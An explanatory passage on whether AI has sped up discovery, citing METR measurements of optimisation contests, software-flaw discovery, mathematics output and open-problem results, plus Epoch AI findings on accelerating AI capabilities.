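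Another contest suggests that neither labour nor computing is always the obstacle. In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants train a program to recognise small images, which takes less than three seconds on a single chip. An AI system cut the record time by about 23%, but METR found no clear acceleration over the contest's history. Such short experiments can't be holding people back. The remaining improvements may be hard to find, or few people may be trying.

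### Whether discoveries have sped up

METR looked for acceleration in public records of discoveries up to August 2026. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software flaws, some in mathematics and no clear acceleration in optimisation, where it examined seven problems, including the two speedruns. The chess program Stockfish has kept improving at about its usual rate, and a language model is credited in only one change to its code, which made it 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems, became 13% faster in its 2024 release and 0.6% faster in 2025. METR calls the absence of a change "somewhat of a puzzle", since researchers had reported that models could improve on the best known solutions at trivial cost.

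The number of new mathematics papers has risen quickly. In combinatorics, submissions to the preprint site arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. But more papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers on the site didn't contain more theorems, tables or figures than before, and that errors in theorems hadn't become less common since 2022. Output per author had grown, but mainly because papers had more co-authors.

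Solutions to well-known problems are better evidence. METR counted three results on established lists of open problems that mathematicians had obtained with AI in 2026. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was on a 1998 list of problems for the next century. METR considers three results only weak evidence of acceleration. But a mathematician's hourly rate is irrelevant for these three problems, because nobody had been able to solve them before at any price.

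This pattern partly fits the cost argument. Mathematics needs little computing apart from the agents, and a program can check some proofs, so cheap labour should help there first. But METR's data showed no acceleration in improvements to the best known bound on how fast computers can multiply large matrices, which also depend only on proof. METR offers other explanations for the differences between fields. People may have spent far more money on looking for software flaws than on optimisation, models may be better at some kinds of problem, and companies may keep their most valuable discoveries secret.

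Secrecy matters most for AI research, because laboratories have strong reasons not to publish a cheaper way to train models. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Claude will help with developing frontier models, so outsiders' results may understate what its own staff can do. The models that laboratories release are indirect evidence of their progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. Cheap AI labour could have contributed, but reasoning models were also a new method, which can speed up progress even if people found it without AI.
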